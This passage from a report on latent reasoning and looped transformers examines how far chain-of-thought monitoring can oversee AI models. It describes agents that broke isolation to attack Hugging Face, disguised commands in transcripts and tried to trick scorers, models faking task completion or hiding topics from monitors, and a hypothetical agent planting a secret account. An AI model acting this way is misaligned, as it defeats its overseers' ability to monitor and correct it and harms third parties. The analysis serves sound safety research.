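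The resulting models matched those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts and did better when given 32 attempts at each problem. They worked best when researchers trained them on blends and then ran them on ordinary tokens, which would let a monitor still read all of their reasoning. Blends also don't necessarily shorten reasoning. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) applied a similar idea to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose reasoning averaged 6,517 tokens after training on blends and 5,298 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

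Published work so far gives frontier developers little reason to switch to continuous thoughts. Training with Coconut or CODI also requires written solutions, so a developer would still have to produce readable reasoning first.

### From shorter text to codes and vectors

Developers who want cheaper reasoning don't have to go all the way to vectors. They can keep the words and use fewer of them.

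A length penalty shortens reasoning by lowering the reward for each token. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and each token of reasoning subtracts 0.0005. A model that writes 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time averages 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If it writes 300 tokens and is right 80% of the time, it averages 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65, so training favours the shorter style even though it makes twice as many mistakes. The developer chooses how much accuracy to give up for brevity by setting the size of the penalty. Developers can also prune the reasoning, either by cutting tokens that contribute little and training the model on what is left, or by rewarding the model for managing with fewer tokens. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) lists several such methods, including some that teach a model when to answer without reasoning.

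A model's reasoning can at first be shortened with almost no loss of accuracy. When Yerram and colleagues trained the small Llama on its own correct solutions to MATH problems, its reasoning fell from 827 tokens to 350 and its accuracy only from 24.0% to 23.8%. The original lengths varied enormously, so much of the reduction may have come from eliminating a few extremely long outputs. On school arithmetic, the same Llama did better after training on bare equations than on full sentences. A reader can check every calculation in the equations, but has to work out from the question what the numbers represent, for example that 30 is the number of minutes spent on crosswords.

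Forcing a model to stop reasoning early lowers its accuracy more. Ramji and colleagues stopped an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model after 32 tokens of written reasoning, and its score on 500 MATH problems dropped from 92.6% to 80.8%. The model hadn't learned to reason briefly, though, so this result is weak evidence about models that have.

*Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and replaces whole stretches of text with learned codes. It first trains a separate network to turn each block of 16 text tokens into one of 1,024 codes, and to turn the codes back into text. It then replaces the beginning of each written solution, up to 256 tokens, with the matching codes and trains a language model on the mixture. Keeping the later steps in words seems to help. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 37.9% on seven mathematics tests with the mixture, but only 15.0% when everything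 was replaced with codes.

The decoding network, which Su and colleagues present as an answer to safety concerns, is at best a partial one. A choice among 1,024 codes carries only 10 bits, too few to determine the wording of 16 tokens, so the decoder has to infer much of the text from the question. Its reconstruction might be plausible but omit the one odd detail a monitor needed to see.

Ramji and colleagues at IBM replace the whole written chain of reasoning with tokens that start out with no meaning. They add 64 new tokens to the vocabulary and let the model write up to 128 of them before it answers. A chain looks something like "C AE F A BB D".

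To give the new tokens a use, the researchers first show the model a question, a written solution, a string of the tokens and the answer. They block attention from the answer to the written solution, so anything useful in the solution has to reach the answer through the new tokens. The model then practises producing the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards the strings that lead to good answers.

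On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored within 2 points of its written reasoning with less than a tenth of the tokens, the strongest result for unreadable reasoning in this group of papers. However, Qwen ran with its built-in reasoning mode switched off, so the comparison was not with the best written reasoning it can do. An older method, which gradually removes the written steps and puts nothing in their place, already scored 88.6%, against 90.8% for the new tokens. On AIME, a much harder competition, the model still produced 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of those could be the new tokens, so nearly all the rest must have been ordinary text in its response.

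Packing several steps into one vector leaves the least to read. Yerram and colleagues tried a less extreme version that averages the embeddings of two to four neighbouring tokens. The model picks the tokens for a whole block at once, and the next pass receives only their average. Researchers can still inspect the tokens, in which the words were mostly right but the arithmetic had lost signs and malformed expressions. Averaging may contribute to these errors because it doesn't record order, so "8 − 5" and "5 − 8" come out the same. CODI reasons in vectors, with no tokens to inspect, although researchers have had some success in decoding the vectors.

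| What the model reasons in | Model | Length in tokens or vectors | Accuracy | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own correct solutions (Yerram and colleagues) | Llama, 1 billion | 827 → 350 | 24.0% → 23.8% | Ordinary text |
| Equations instead of sentences (Yerram and colleagues) | Llama, 1 billion | 70 → 27 | 53.7% → 61.9% | Sums without explanations |
| Codes for the early steps (Su and colleagues) | Llama, 8 billion | 579 → 514 | 33.4% → 37.9% | Some codes, then text |
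| 64 new tokens (Ramji and colleagues) | Qwen, 8 billion | 1,671 → 144 | 92.6% → 90.8% | Arbitrary symbols |
| Averages of two tokens (Yerram and colleagues) | Llama, 1 billion | 27 → 12 | 61.9% → 53.3% | Tokens in pairs |
| Six continuous thoughts, CODI (Yerram and colleagues) | Llama, 1 billion | 27 → 6 | 61.9% → 53.0% | No text |

The rows use different tests, so results can be compared only within a row. Readability doesn't fall steadily as the reasoning gets shorter. The IBM model has a standard architecture and picks its tokens one at a time, yet its reasoning is as unreadable to people as a vector. Redwood Research's rule covers this case because the tokens are new outputs with no human origin, but a monitor that checked only whether the model was producing tokens would miss it.

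### A hard case: odd English

Redwood's rule works less well for a model that keeps its ordinary vocabulary but uses it strangely. Ramji and colleagues give the example of a car that drives from A to B at 60 km/h, rests for half an hour and returns at 80 km/h, taking four hours in all. Written plainly, with d as the distance from A to B, the solution is d/60 + d/80 = 3.5, so 7d/240 = 3.5 and d = 120 km. An invented terse version might read: "4 less half, 3.5. sevens over 240. 120 ok." Anyone who has the question can follow this with a little effort.

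Suppose that after more training the model writes "halfless sevens, lantern, 120", where "lantern" has come to mean that the model has checked the result. A second model reads this and correctly reports what the first one did. Is the reasoning still readable?

By Redwood's rule it is, because every token comes from human writing and nobody has changed how the model treats it. The two tests that Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest give a less clear answer. People could answer only some questions about the reasoning from the text alone. And training optimised these words first to imitate people and later to produce right answers, so their origin in human writing no longer guarantees that they keep their usual meaning.

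If an unrelated model can follow the text with no special training, the text still relies on the English that both models learned from people, and a person could probably learn to read it too. If only copies or close relatives of the first model can follow it, the text is a private code written in English words. Such a code would be more misleading than IBM's symbols, because nobody thinks they understand "AE F A", but a reader can easily assume that a familiar word still has its usual meaning.

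Even in the better case, people have to rely on the monitoring model's account of what it read. A sensible standard is therefore that an unrelated model and a patient person, given the same text, can answer the same factual questions about it. This test would have to be repeated during training, since later text might fail even if earlier text passed.

### How the words can drift

A chain of thought only needs to be usable by the model that generates it. The same weights produce a token in one pass and process it in the next, so a shorthand can work even if no one else understands it.

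Reinforcement learning could gradually remove connecting phrases from a model's reasoning. Among thousands of attempts at a problem, some leave out such a phrase. If those attempts succeed as often as the rest, nothing discourages the omission, and under a length penalty they receive slightly more reward. Training then makes them more common, and the next round starts from the shorter style. Hao and colleagues argue that most words in a chain of thought serve fluency and contribute little to the reasoning. If so, the first words to disappear would be the ones that help a human reader most, such as "because", "so the user wants" or "which means that".

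Ramji and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which improved through reinforcement learning even though it mixed languages in its reasoning. Their own experiment shows that a model can reason in a private notation without any change of architecture. When they shuffled the 64-token model's symbols, its score on MATH fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, so the order of the symbols carried information. During reinforcement learning, the model also came to use a few symbols far more often than the rest, much as people do with words in any human language.

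In the same experiment, the symbols brought no benefit when the model was trained with reinforcement learning alone, without first learning from written solutions. It scored 82.0%, against 82.4% before any training. Coconut failed in a similar way without its curriculum. Neither model could develop a useful code from scratch. Drift that begins in English doesn't face this obstacle, because the text remains useful at every stage, and for the same reason the drift is likely to be gradual. Developers can also slow it by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting version, as the IBM researchers did in their own training.

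## Recurrent-depth models, which reuse their layers

Coconut and its successors replace written reasoning with vectors or codes. Recurrent-depth models, the looped transformers described in Kahn's report on GPT-6 Astra, still output an ordinary token at the end of every forward pass.

### From input to output

Most recent looped models borrow their layout from Huginn, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) presented in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Huginn's entry layers turn the text into hidden states, a middle block of layers revises those states r times, and the exit layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. In symbols:

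- e = P(x)
- s₀ = random numbers
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r
- p = C(sᵣ)

Here x is the text so far, P the entry layers, R the repeated block, C the exit layers and p the list of probabilities. Each new token starts from a fresh random state. Huginn has two entry layers, four layers in the repeated block and two exit layers. When the block runs 32 times, each token takes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer steps, although the model stores only eight layers.

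The processed input e goes into every loop. An old method for finding square roots shows why. To find √10, one takes a guess, averages it with 10 divided by the guess, and repeats. Starting from 5, this gives 3.5, then 3.179, then 3.1623, which is correct to four decimal places. Each round applies the same rule and needs the number 10 again. Almost any positive starting guess leads to the same answer, and after a few rounds the answer barely changes. Geiping and colleagues wanted their looped block to behave like this, and starting it from random numbers encourages it to reach the same result from any starting point.

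### How the number of loops is set

The simplest choice is to fix the number of repeats, r. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes, runs its 22 layers twice for every token. During Huginn's training, r varied randomly, averaging 32 but occasionally going much higher. Whoever runs the finished model can then choose r.

The number of loops can also vary from token to token. Huginn's software can compare the next-token probabilities after each loop with those from the loop before, and stop looping when the two barely differ. On one set of test questions, the model used about 3.5 more loops per token for moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics. Stopping early lowered its score on a conversation test only from 5.63 to 5.56.

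Ouro, a pair of looped models from ByteDance and several universities, learns when to stop. As Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, a small added component, the exit gate, gives a probability λ of stopping after each loop. The probability of having stopped by loop n is:

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ)

The model stops when this total passes a threshold q. If λ₁ is 0.3, λ₂ is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the total is 0.3 after one loop and 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 after two, so the model stops there. With an average of 2.5 loops, the smaller Ouro model scored 66% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with about 67% when it ran all four. However, Raschka points out that the released software seems to run all four loops before choosing which output to use, which saves no computation.

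### From Universal Transformers to Ouro

The idea of reusing layers is almost as old as the transformer. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the stack of different layers with one layer applied repeatedly. On English-to-German translation, the model scored 28.9 on a standard quality scale, compared with 28.0 for an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters. A halting mechanism let the model spend a different number of steps on each word. On simple reading puzzles, it averaged 2.3 steps when the answer depended on one fact and 3.8 when it depended on three. But the mechanism slightly worsened translation. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), later researchers found this kind of mechanism unstable, and many left it out.

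Geiping and colleagues scaled looping to 3.5 billion parameters and 800 billion training tokens with Huginn. They also trained a model of the same size that went through the middle block only once. After each had trained on 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 10.2% of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems and the other model solved 2.2%. Huginn did more than 16 times as many layer steps per token, so its lead shows only that the extra computation helped.

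Huginn's developers did not train an ordinary model with equal computation, but their tables allow a rough comparison. They estimate that training Huginn took about as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. Multiplying that parameter count by Huginn's training tokens gives a total close to that of OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens. OLMo 2 did much better, scoring 66% on GSM8K against Huginn's 42%, and 61% on MMLU against 31%. Part of this gap is due to data and training methods, since Huginn was trained in a single academic run on an untested mixture of text.

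Ouro was more competitive. Its two models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and each runs all its layers four times. The smaller one beat Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model of similar size, by 67.4% to 62.5% on MMLU and by 78.9% to 70.3% on GSM8K. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much compute per token as one pass through 10.4 billion, so the fairest comparison for the larger one is Gemma 3 12B. The larger Ouro model scored higher than Gemma on nine of the twelve tests that Zhu and colleagues ran.

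The training data differed here too. Ouro's later stages were heavy in mathematics, code and worked solutions, which probably accounts for some of its lead on those subjects. Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained very small models on identical data to evaluate long arithmetic expressions without writing any steps. On the longest expressions, a model with three layers run four times got 92.2% right, compared with 34.8% for a model with twelve different layers. A model with six layers run twice did no better than the twelve-layer model. In another experiment, looped and ordinary models both memorised about 2 bits of information per parameter. Looping seems to help a model combine facts but does not help it store them.

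### Looping at equal computation

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) asked directly what one extra loop is worth. For *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, they trained 116 small models that all took about 20 layer steps per token. Some had 20 different layers, while others repeated a smaller block two, four or eight times. They then fitted a formula for a looped model's effective size:

N_effective = N_once + r^φ × N_looped

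N_once counts the parameters that the model uses once per token, and N_looped counts those it uses r times. φ measures how much repeating a layer helps, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as adding a new layer). The best fit was 0.46, so a block run four times is worth 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 different blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

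These looped models did worse because they had fewer parameters for the same amount of computation. A mixture-of-experts model can avoid this by storing more experts without running more of them for each token. *SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, takes this approach. In one example, a model runs the middle six of its twelve layers twice. To offset the extra computation, the researchers narrowed its hidden states from 1,280 numbers to 1,056, then raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the lost parameters. Computation, parameters and working memory were all within 4% of the ordinary model's.

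With those three budgets matched, looping saved between 6.8% and 18.0% of training computation for the same quality of prediction, depending on the size of the budget and the share of experts in use. The tests went up to 54 billion parameters. Savings grew with the budget, but estimates beyond the tested range are too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

Loopie, from IQuest Research, gets its advantage from using hardware more efficiently. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare it with their own version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Loopie has 20 billion parameters and runs each layer twice before moving to the next. It does about 42% more arithmetic per token, but it stores fewer layers' results during training, which frees memory for larger batches. Chips process larger batches more efficiently, so a training step takes the same time. Loopie was behind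 at first, overtook the Qwen3 model after about 600 billion tokens, and was still ahead when the comparison ended at 800 billion. The result matters to developers who pay for chips by the hour, but it does not show that looping makes better use of each calculation.

Both projects settled on two loops. When *SMELT* held computation fixed, three or four loops still did better than no looping but worse than two loops, because each extra loop required a narrower model. Nanbeige's developers also found that a third loop helped too little to justify the extra computation.

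### Training, memory and diminishing returns

To train a network, software works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. In a looped model, this calculation goes through the same layers once per loop and needs stored results from every loop. Geiping and colleagues reduced the computation and storage by working back through only the last eight loops. Schwethelm and colleagues tested a similar shortcut. It cut training computation per token by about 30%, which let them train on more text, and the models predicted better overall. But φ fell from 0.45 to 0.38, probably because the early loops no longer got an accurate training signal.

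Repetition also makes training unstable. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state. The outputs of N different layers point in partly random directions, so their sum grows roughly with √N, whereas the outputs of a repeated layer point in much the same direction, so their sum grows with N. Over 16 passes, the sum grows by a factor of 16 instead of 4. *Loop-μP* (2026) finds that dividing each addition by N keeps the size of the hidden state steady.

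Huginn's first two training runs failed. In the first, the hidden states for all the tokens became nearly identical. In the second, the model learned not to use its extra loops, so 32 passes gave the same results as one. Ouro's developers cut its loops from eight to four after sudden jumps in the training error. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) tests ways to stabilise deeper looping in models of about 100 and 350 million parameters, but some of its runs still never recovered from such jumps.

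Existing software caused another problem when Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro. The fast programs that generate practice answers assume that every token takes the same route through the model, and Ouro's early exits broke that assumption. Training with a fixed four loops ran normally but brought no improvement.

A looped model also needs more memory when it writes, because each loop has its own cache of results for earlier tokens. Four loops need four times the space. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) says that this and the added delay make many loops impractical on devices with little memory. Zhu and colleagues partly solved the memory problem by keeping only the last loop's results while Ouro was writing, though it still needed all four sets while reading the prompt. Its GSM8K score barely changed, and its score on 500 harder MATH problems fell from 82.4% to 80.4%. Keeping only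 the first loop's results ruined its performance.

Some tasks benefit from more loops than others. Huginn came close to its best score after eight loops on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage, but its arithmetic kept improving for longer. On a set of science questions, its score levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples in the prompt, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) ran four-layer models up to 12 times and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of layer steps. By that rule, going from four loops to eight improves accuracy only as much as going from one to two, but takes four times as much extra computation.

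### Looping within a token and carrying states across tokens

The word "recurrent" also describes an older design, the recurrent neural network, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a hidden state from each token to the next. Looped transformers instead apply the same layers repeatedly to each token.

Models that loop their layers within each token have the same limit as ordinary transformers, because a result from the last loop can reach the first loop of a later token only through the text. Four loops make the chain of unwritten steps up to four times as long, but this maximum length doesn't grow as the model writes.

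If the model also passes its last hidden state to the next token, information has a second way back to the bottom layers, and the chain can grow with every token. The Full-bandwidth transformer, an August 2026 design that Raschka describes, does this by mixing each new token with the final hidden state from the previous token and using the mixture as its next input. The model still writes a token at every step, and a reader would see nothing unusual, but the reasoning no longer has to pass through those tokens. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model, the written reasoning became shorter without a loss of accuracy, but this effect disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions.

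Huginn can switch from one kind of recurrence to the other without retraining. When Geiping and colleagues started each token from the previous token's final state instead of random numbers, the model needed one or two fewer loops to settle. This link between tokens probably carried little information forward, because the block had learned to reach the same result from any start. A model trained with the link could learn to pass more information through it.

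Ouro's memory-saving trick opens a similar route, which Zhu and colleagues do not discuss. Ordinarily, the first loop on a new token reads the first loop's results for earlier tokens. If the cache holds only last-loop results, the first loop reads those instead and can continue from where the fourth loop stopped. Each new token can then add about three more passes through the layers to a chain of computation that never goes through the text. Ouro did not learn to use this route because the researchers changed the cache only after training. But a developer could make the same change to save memory, continue training, and unintentionally remove the checkpoint.

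One reason for developers to prefer looping within a token is faster training. Dehghani and colleagues stressed that their model revised all the words of a text at once, whereas a recurrent network must process them one after another. Carrying states across tokens makes the processing sequential again, which also slowed Coconut's training.

### A deeper network, or a setting that can be raised

A looped transformer with a fixed number of loops is equivalent to a deeper transformer in which some layers have the same weights. Dehghani and colleagues made this point in 2018, and it has become the main argument that a few loops are harmless. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, endorses the view that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. It suggests that the looped model may be slightly easier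 to monitor, because sharing weights limits what the layers can do.

The published models mostly fit this view.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Layers stored | Loops | Layer steps per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 0.8 trillion | 8 | 32 on average, middle four layers | 132 |
| Ouro, smaller | 1.4 billion | 7.7 trillion | 24 | 4, all layers | 96 |
| Ouro, larger | 2.6 billion | 7.7 trillion | 48 | 4, all layers | 192 |
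| Loopie | 20 billion | 0.8 trillion in the comparison | 27 | 2, all layers | 54 |
| Largest *SMELT* model | 54 billion | 0.2 trillion | 30 | 2, middle half | 45 |

Loopie takes 54 layer steps per token, only slightly more than the 48 taken by the ordinary model it is compared with. The two largest models in the table are also the shallowest.

Looping may also help overseers. Ouro can produce an output after any loop, so a monitor could record what the model would have written at each stage. One commenter on the LessWrong post tried this and found that the output never changed for more than 95% of tokens. The remaining tokens show where the extra loops made a difference, but they give little indication of why.

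The same post also sets out the reply, which is that an operator can change a looped model's depth after training by changing the number of loops. An ordinary model's depth is fixed, so a developer who wants a deeper one has to train it at greater expense. A company could release a looped model with two loops, see a competitor pull ahead, and switch to eight within a day.

Whether this would work depends on how the company trained the model. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops and can make use of 64, twice its training average. Ouro was trained with four and can't go far beyond that. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, the reasoning version of the larger Ouro model got 70.3% right with three loops, 64.7% with four and 39.0% with eight. Raising the number would at least require further training, though possibly much less than a deeper model built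 from scratch would need. The range of loops used in training is therefore more informative than the number in the released model.

Cost also limits the number of loops, and so far it has favoured two. However, *SMELT* cites a 2026 study by Prairie and colleagues, who found that the best number of loops rises with the training budget. They kept the number of parameters fixed, so a larger budget could go only into more loops or more text. That constraint applies to a company building a model for phones, where memory is scarce. A frontier developer can also spend the money on a bigger model, and nobody has published a test of whether many loops would still be worthwhile at that scale.

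## What written reasoning shows overseers, and whether anything could replace it

A model that loops its layers a few times still writes out most of its reasoning, while one that runs for hundreds of steps on its own hidden states may write out none. With the second kind of model, overseers would lose whatever they now learn from the text and couldn't learn from hidden states. The first premise of the lock-in argument is that they learn a lot from the text and can't yet learn it any other way.

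### How OpenAI scored its monitors

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measures how much monitors gain from the chain of thought. It uses three kinds of evaluation, 13 in total.

In an intervention evaluation, researchers change one thing in the prompt and see whether the model behaves differently. For example, they add to a multiple-choice question that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model then picks D much more often, the hint has influenced it, and the monitor has to find signs of that influence.

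Process evaluations use problems with only a few known solution methods. One physics question asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Experts listed three ways to solve it, all of which use relativity. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find evidence of it.

In an outcome-property evaluation, what the model did can be inferred from the result. If a programming task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor's task is to detect the cheating.

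The researchers score a monitor with a measure they call g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of other cases that it leaves alone)

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 500 runs. A monitor flags 90 of these and raises 20 false alarms in the other 400. Its score is the share of cheating runs it flags times the share of other runs it correctly leaves unflagged, or 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A later model cheats in only 20 of 500 runs. If the monitor is just as good at telling cheating runs from the rest, it flags 18 of the 20 and raises 24 false alarms. Most of its alarms are now false, but its score is still 0.855, so researchers can use the score to compare models that misbehave at different rates. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 0, even though it would classify 96% of the later model's runs correctly, and one that guessed at random would score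 0.25.

The hint tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell whether a particular answer came from the hint. For example, a model might pick D 25% of the time by guessing. When a professor's hint points to D, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D 85% of the time. The researchers see only the 25% and the 85%, so they can conclude that the hint caused at least 60 of every 85 D answers. A monitor that flags that share (71%) gets a perfect score for catching answers caused by the hint. But the hint actually caused 80 of the 85, so the monitor could miss a quarter of these and still get a perfect score. A low score is therefore better evidence that a monitor misses cases than a high score is that it catches them.

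Each monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions (the model's tool use, the results and its final answer), or everything. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did clearly better than those that saw only the actions, at every level of reasoning effort. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Guan and colleagues treat the action-only score, which was middling at best, as an estimate of how well monitors would do if models stopped reasoning in text.

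In the outcome tests, with one exception, the cases the researchers found where monitors appeared to miss misbehaviour seemed to come from wrong labels. False alarms were more common than misses. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so a smaller model that reasons for longer can be easier to oversee than a larger one that reasons briefly. Of the models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the reasoning that was hardest to monitor, but its actions were relatively easy to monitor. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have helped them understand other OpenAI models.

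The researchers also asked models about their behaviour afterwards, with questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The models were more forthcoming in the reasoning they wrote before answering than in what they told the user, and OpenAI reports that monitors gained more from the reasoning than from the answers.

A model with an unusual architecture can still write reasoning that overseers can monitor. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested a model that drafts a whole block of text at once and then refines it. The model was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, perhaps because it still wrote its blocks in sequence and could read the earlier ones. But DiffusionGemma still reasons in text, so the result is weak evidence about models that don't.

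### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking ability. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days spent at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited chains of thought.

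The messages and actions showed what the agents had done, and the reasoning helped explain why. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They wanted to trick the program that scored them, and thought Hugging Face might hold clues to how it worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post of the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. An investigator who saw only the break-in could easily have guessed that they did.

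The reasoning also helped because the record of actions was not entirely reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents made it look as if they were running one command while they ran another. The cases investigators found were small, obvious tests. At least 20% of the agents wrote openly about wanting to tamper with their transcripts. They showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer reading the transcripts would have seen the reasoning too.

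Although the reasoning was readable, many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Greenblatt, who worked on the investigation, wrote that September that reasoning in hidden states would have "greatly undermined" it. Nobody can check that judgement by rerunning the incident without readable reasoning.

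A test at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher playing a misbehaving model got past the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

### What models leave out

A chain of thought is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer. Researchers had used hints to show this before OpenAI did, notably Chen, Benton and colleagues in the 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

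Monitoring clearly failed on one of OpenAI's own test sets, called Scruples. In it, a model reads a story from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and judges the author. In some versions, the user claims to be the author or gives an opinion of the author's behaviour, and the monitor has to detect when this has swayed the model's verdict. OpenAI reports "very low monitorability", even with a scoring method that forgives some misses. A company that relied on the chain of thought to check whether its chatbot was flattering people would often miss the flattery.

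The Flaky-tools set was the exception among the outcome tests. In this set, a model can't do what it has been asked because something is missing. One version includes a question about a chart but leaves out the image. Some models pretended to have done the task, and their reasoning showed no sign of this. Guan and colleagues point out that a lie this simple probably doesn't require written reasoning.

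Training can also teach a model to leave things out. The same researchers rewarded a small model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its reasoning became much shorter, and some of it eventually shrank to single filler words such as "Weasel". The evaluations easily detected this. When the researchers instead penalised a model for mentioning three topics, only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop. The model may have had little practice at hiding these topics, which rarely came up in training. Even so, a good average score could hide the loss of the one kind of evidence an overseer needs.

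### Why incomplete text can still be useful

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Guan and colleagues argue that overseers mostly need only monitorability, which is less demanding. An incomplete account can still be monitorable if it includes the one sentence the monitor needs. Faithful reasoning can also fail to be monitorable, for example if it is in French and the monitor can't read French.

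The failures on Scruples and Flaky-tools also fit the distinction between need and habit. Agreeing with a user, or claiming to have seen a chart, takes little calculation. A model can do it within a few forward passes, so the influence appears in the text only if the model happens to mention it. But an ordinary transformer eventually has to write down some of a long plan.

Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up a database, and the agent also wants to leave itself a secret way back in. It could form this intention without writing anything down. But it might need many steps to work out which accounts the administrators check and where a new account would go unnoticed, and it would have to write some of those steps down. Notes about account checks would look out of place in work on database speed, so a monitor could flag them even if the agent never stated its intention.

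The same notes would look ordinary if the company had asked for a security review. This leaves a gap in the case for monitoring, but a much smaller one than people infer when they take the hint experiments to show that chains of thought are worthless.

Models also need to write out their reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the length of tasks models can complete without a chain of thought had doubled roughly every year. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, though it is in most respects an ordinary text-writing model. So overseers may lose some of what they now learn from the text even if no developer adopts latent reasoning.

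### Reading continuous thoughts

The simplest way to read a continuous thought is the logit lens, which puts it through the step that normally picks the model's next token and shows which words or numbers the thought is closest to.

Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, applied interpretability tools to a CODI model that solves three-step arithmetic problems with six continuous thoughts. They found the two intermediate results in the third and fifth thoughts. To check whether the model used these results, they replaced a thought with one from another problem, a technique called patching. Accuracy didn't change when the other problem had the same intermediate result, but when the result was different, the answer changed as expected from the new number.

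Dilgren and Wiegreffe did this kind of reading on a larger scale. For each thought in a Coconut or CODI model, they took the ten closest tokens. A search program then worked backwards from the final answer, looking for every number in a known correct solution. In the problem about crosswords and sudokus, the closest token was 30 at one position, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last, which matches 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

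For GPT-2 with Coconut, the program found the standard solution for 54% of the problems the model got right. This rose to 65% when other valid solutions counted, and to 93% when the program could also take numbers directly from the question. For the other three models, it found a solution for 65% to 71% of right answers when it could use the question's numbers, but only 8% to 17% when it couldn't. These models mostly stored results, not the numbers that went into them. As a check, the researchers searched for five solutions to other problems, and found one of them only 2% to 8% of the time.

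An overseer wouldn't have the correct solution to search for, so another method works without it. This method takes the most likely whole number at each thought and lists the calculations that could have produced it. To test a candidate such as 10 × 3 = 30, it changes the three crosswords in the question to, say, five and checks whether the 30 becomes 50. It makes three such changes for each step. With GPT-2 and Coconut, it could reconstruct the reasoning behind 93% of right answers if one of the three checks had to succeed, and 67% if all three did.

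It did much worse when the model was wrong, by up to 62 percentage points with that model. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 to the 1-billion-parameter Llama also lowered the share by up to 49 points. The researchers tested only 460 problems, chosen because no number appeared twice and each number was a single token.

These failures matter for oversight because the method works best when a model does what people expect and gets the right answer, while a monitor has to catch the model doing something else. Coconut and CODI also learned from written solutions, which probably encouraged them to store the same intermediate results that a person would write down. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the tools may not work on models that learn latent reasoning in some other way, such as during pretraining. They also cite Liang and Pan's *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), which found intermediate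 states in tasks of fewer than three steps, far fewer than a serious plan would have.

### Decodable numbers and the numbers a model uses

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* concludes more confidently that the thoughts are "faithful, compressed encodings" of the reasoning. The researchers averaged neighbouring thoughts and found that a simple linear calculation could then recover the hidden states of a model writing the same step in words.

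Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, show why this doesn't follow from decoding alone. They trained a version of GPT-2 in the same stages as Coconut, but replaced the continuous thoughts with learned placeholder tokens that carried nothing from one step to the next. When they applied the logit lens at those positions, they found more of the correct intermediate results than in CODI. They then removed each model's thoughts or placeholders to see whether it needed them.

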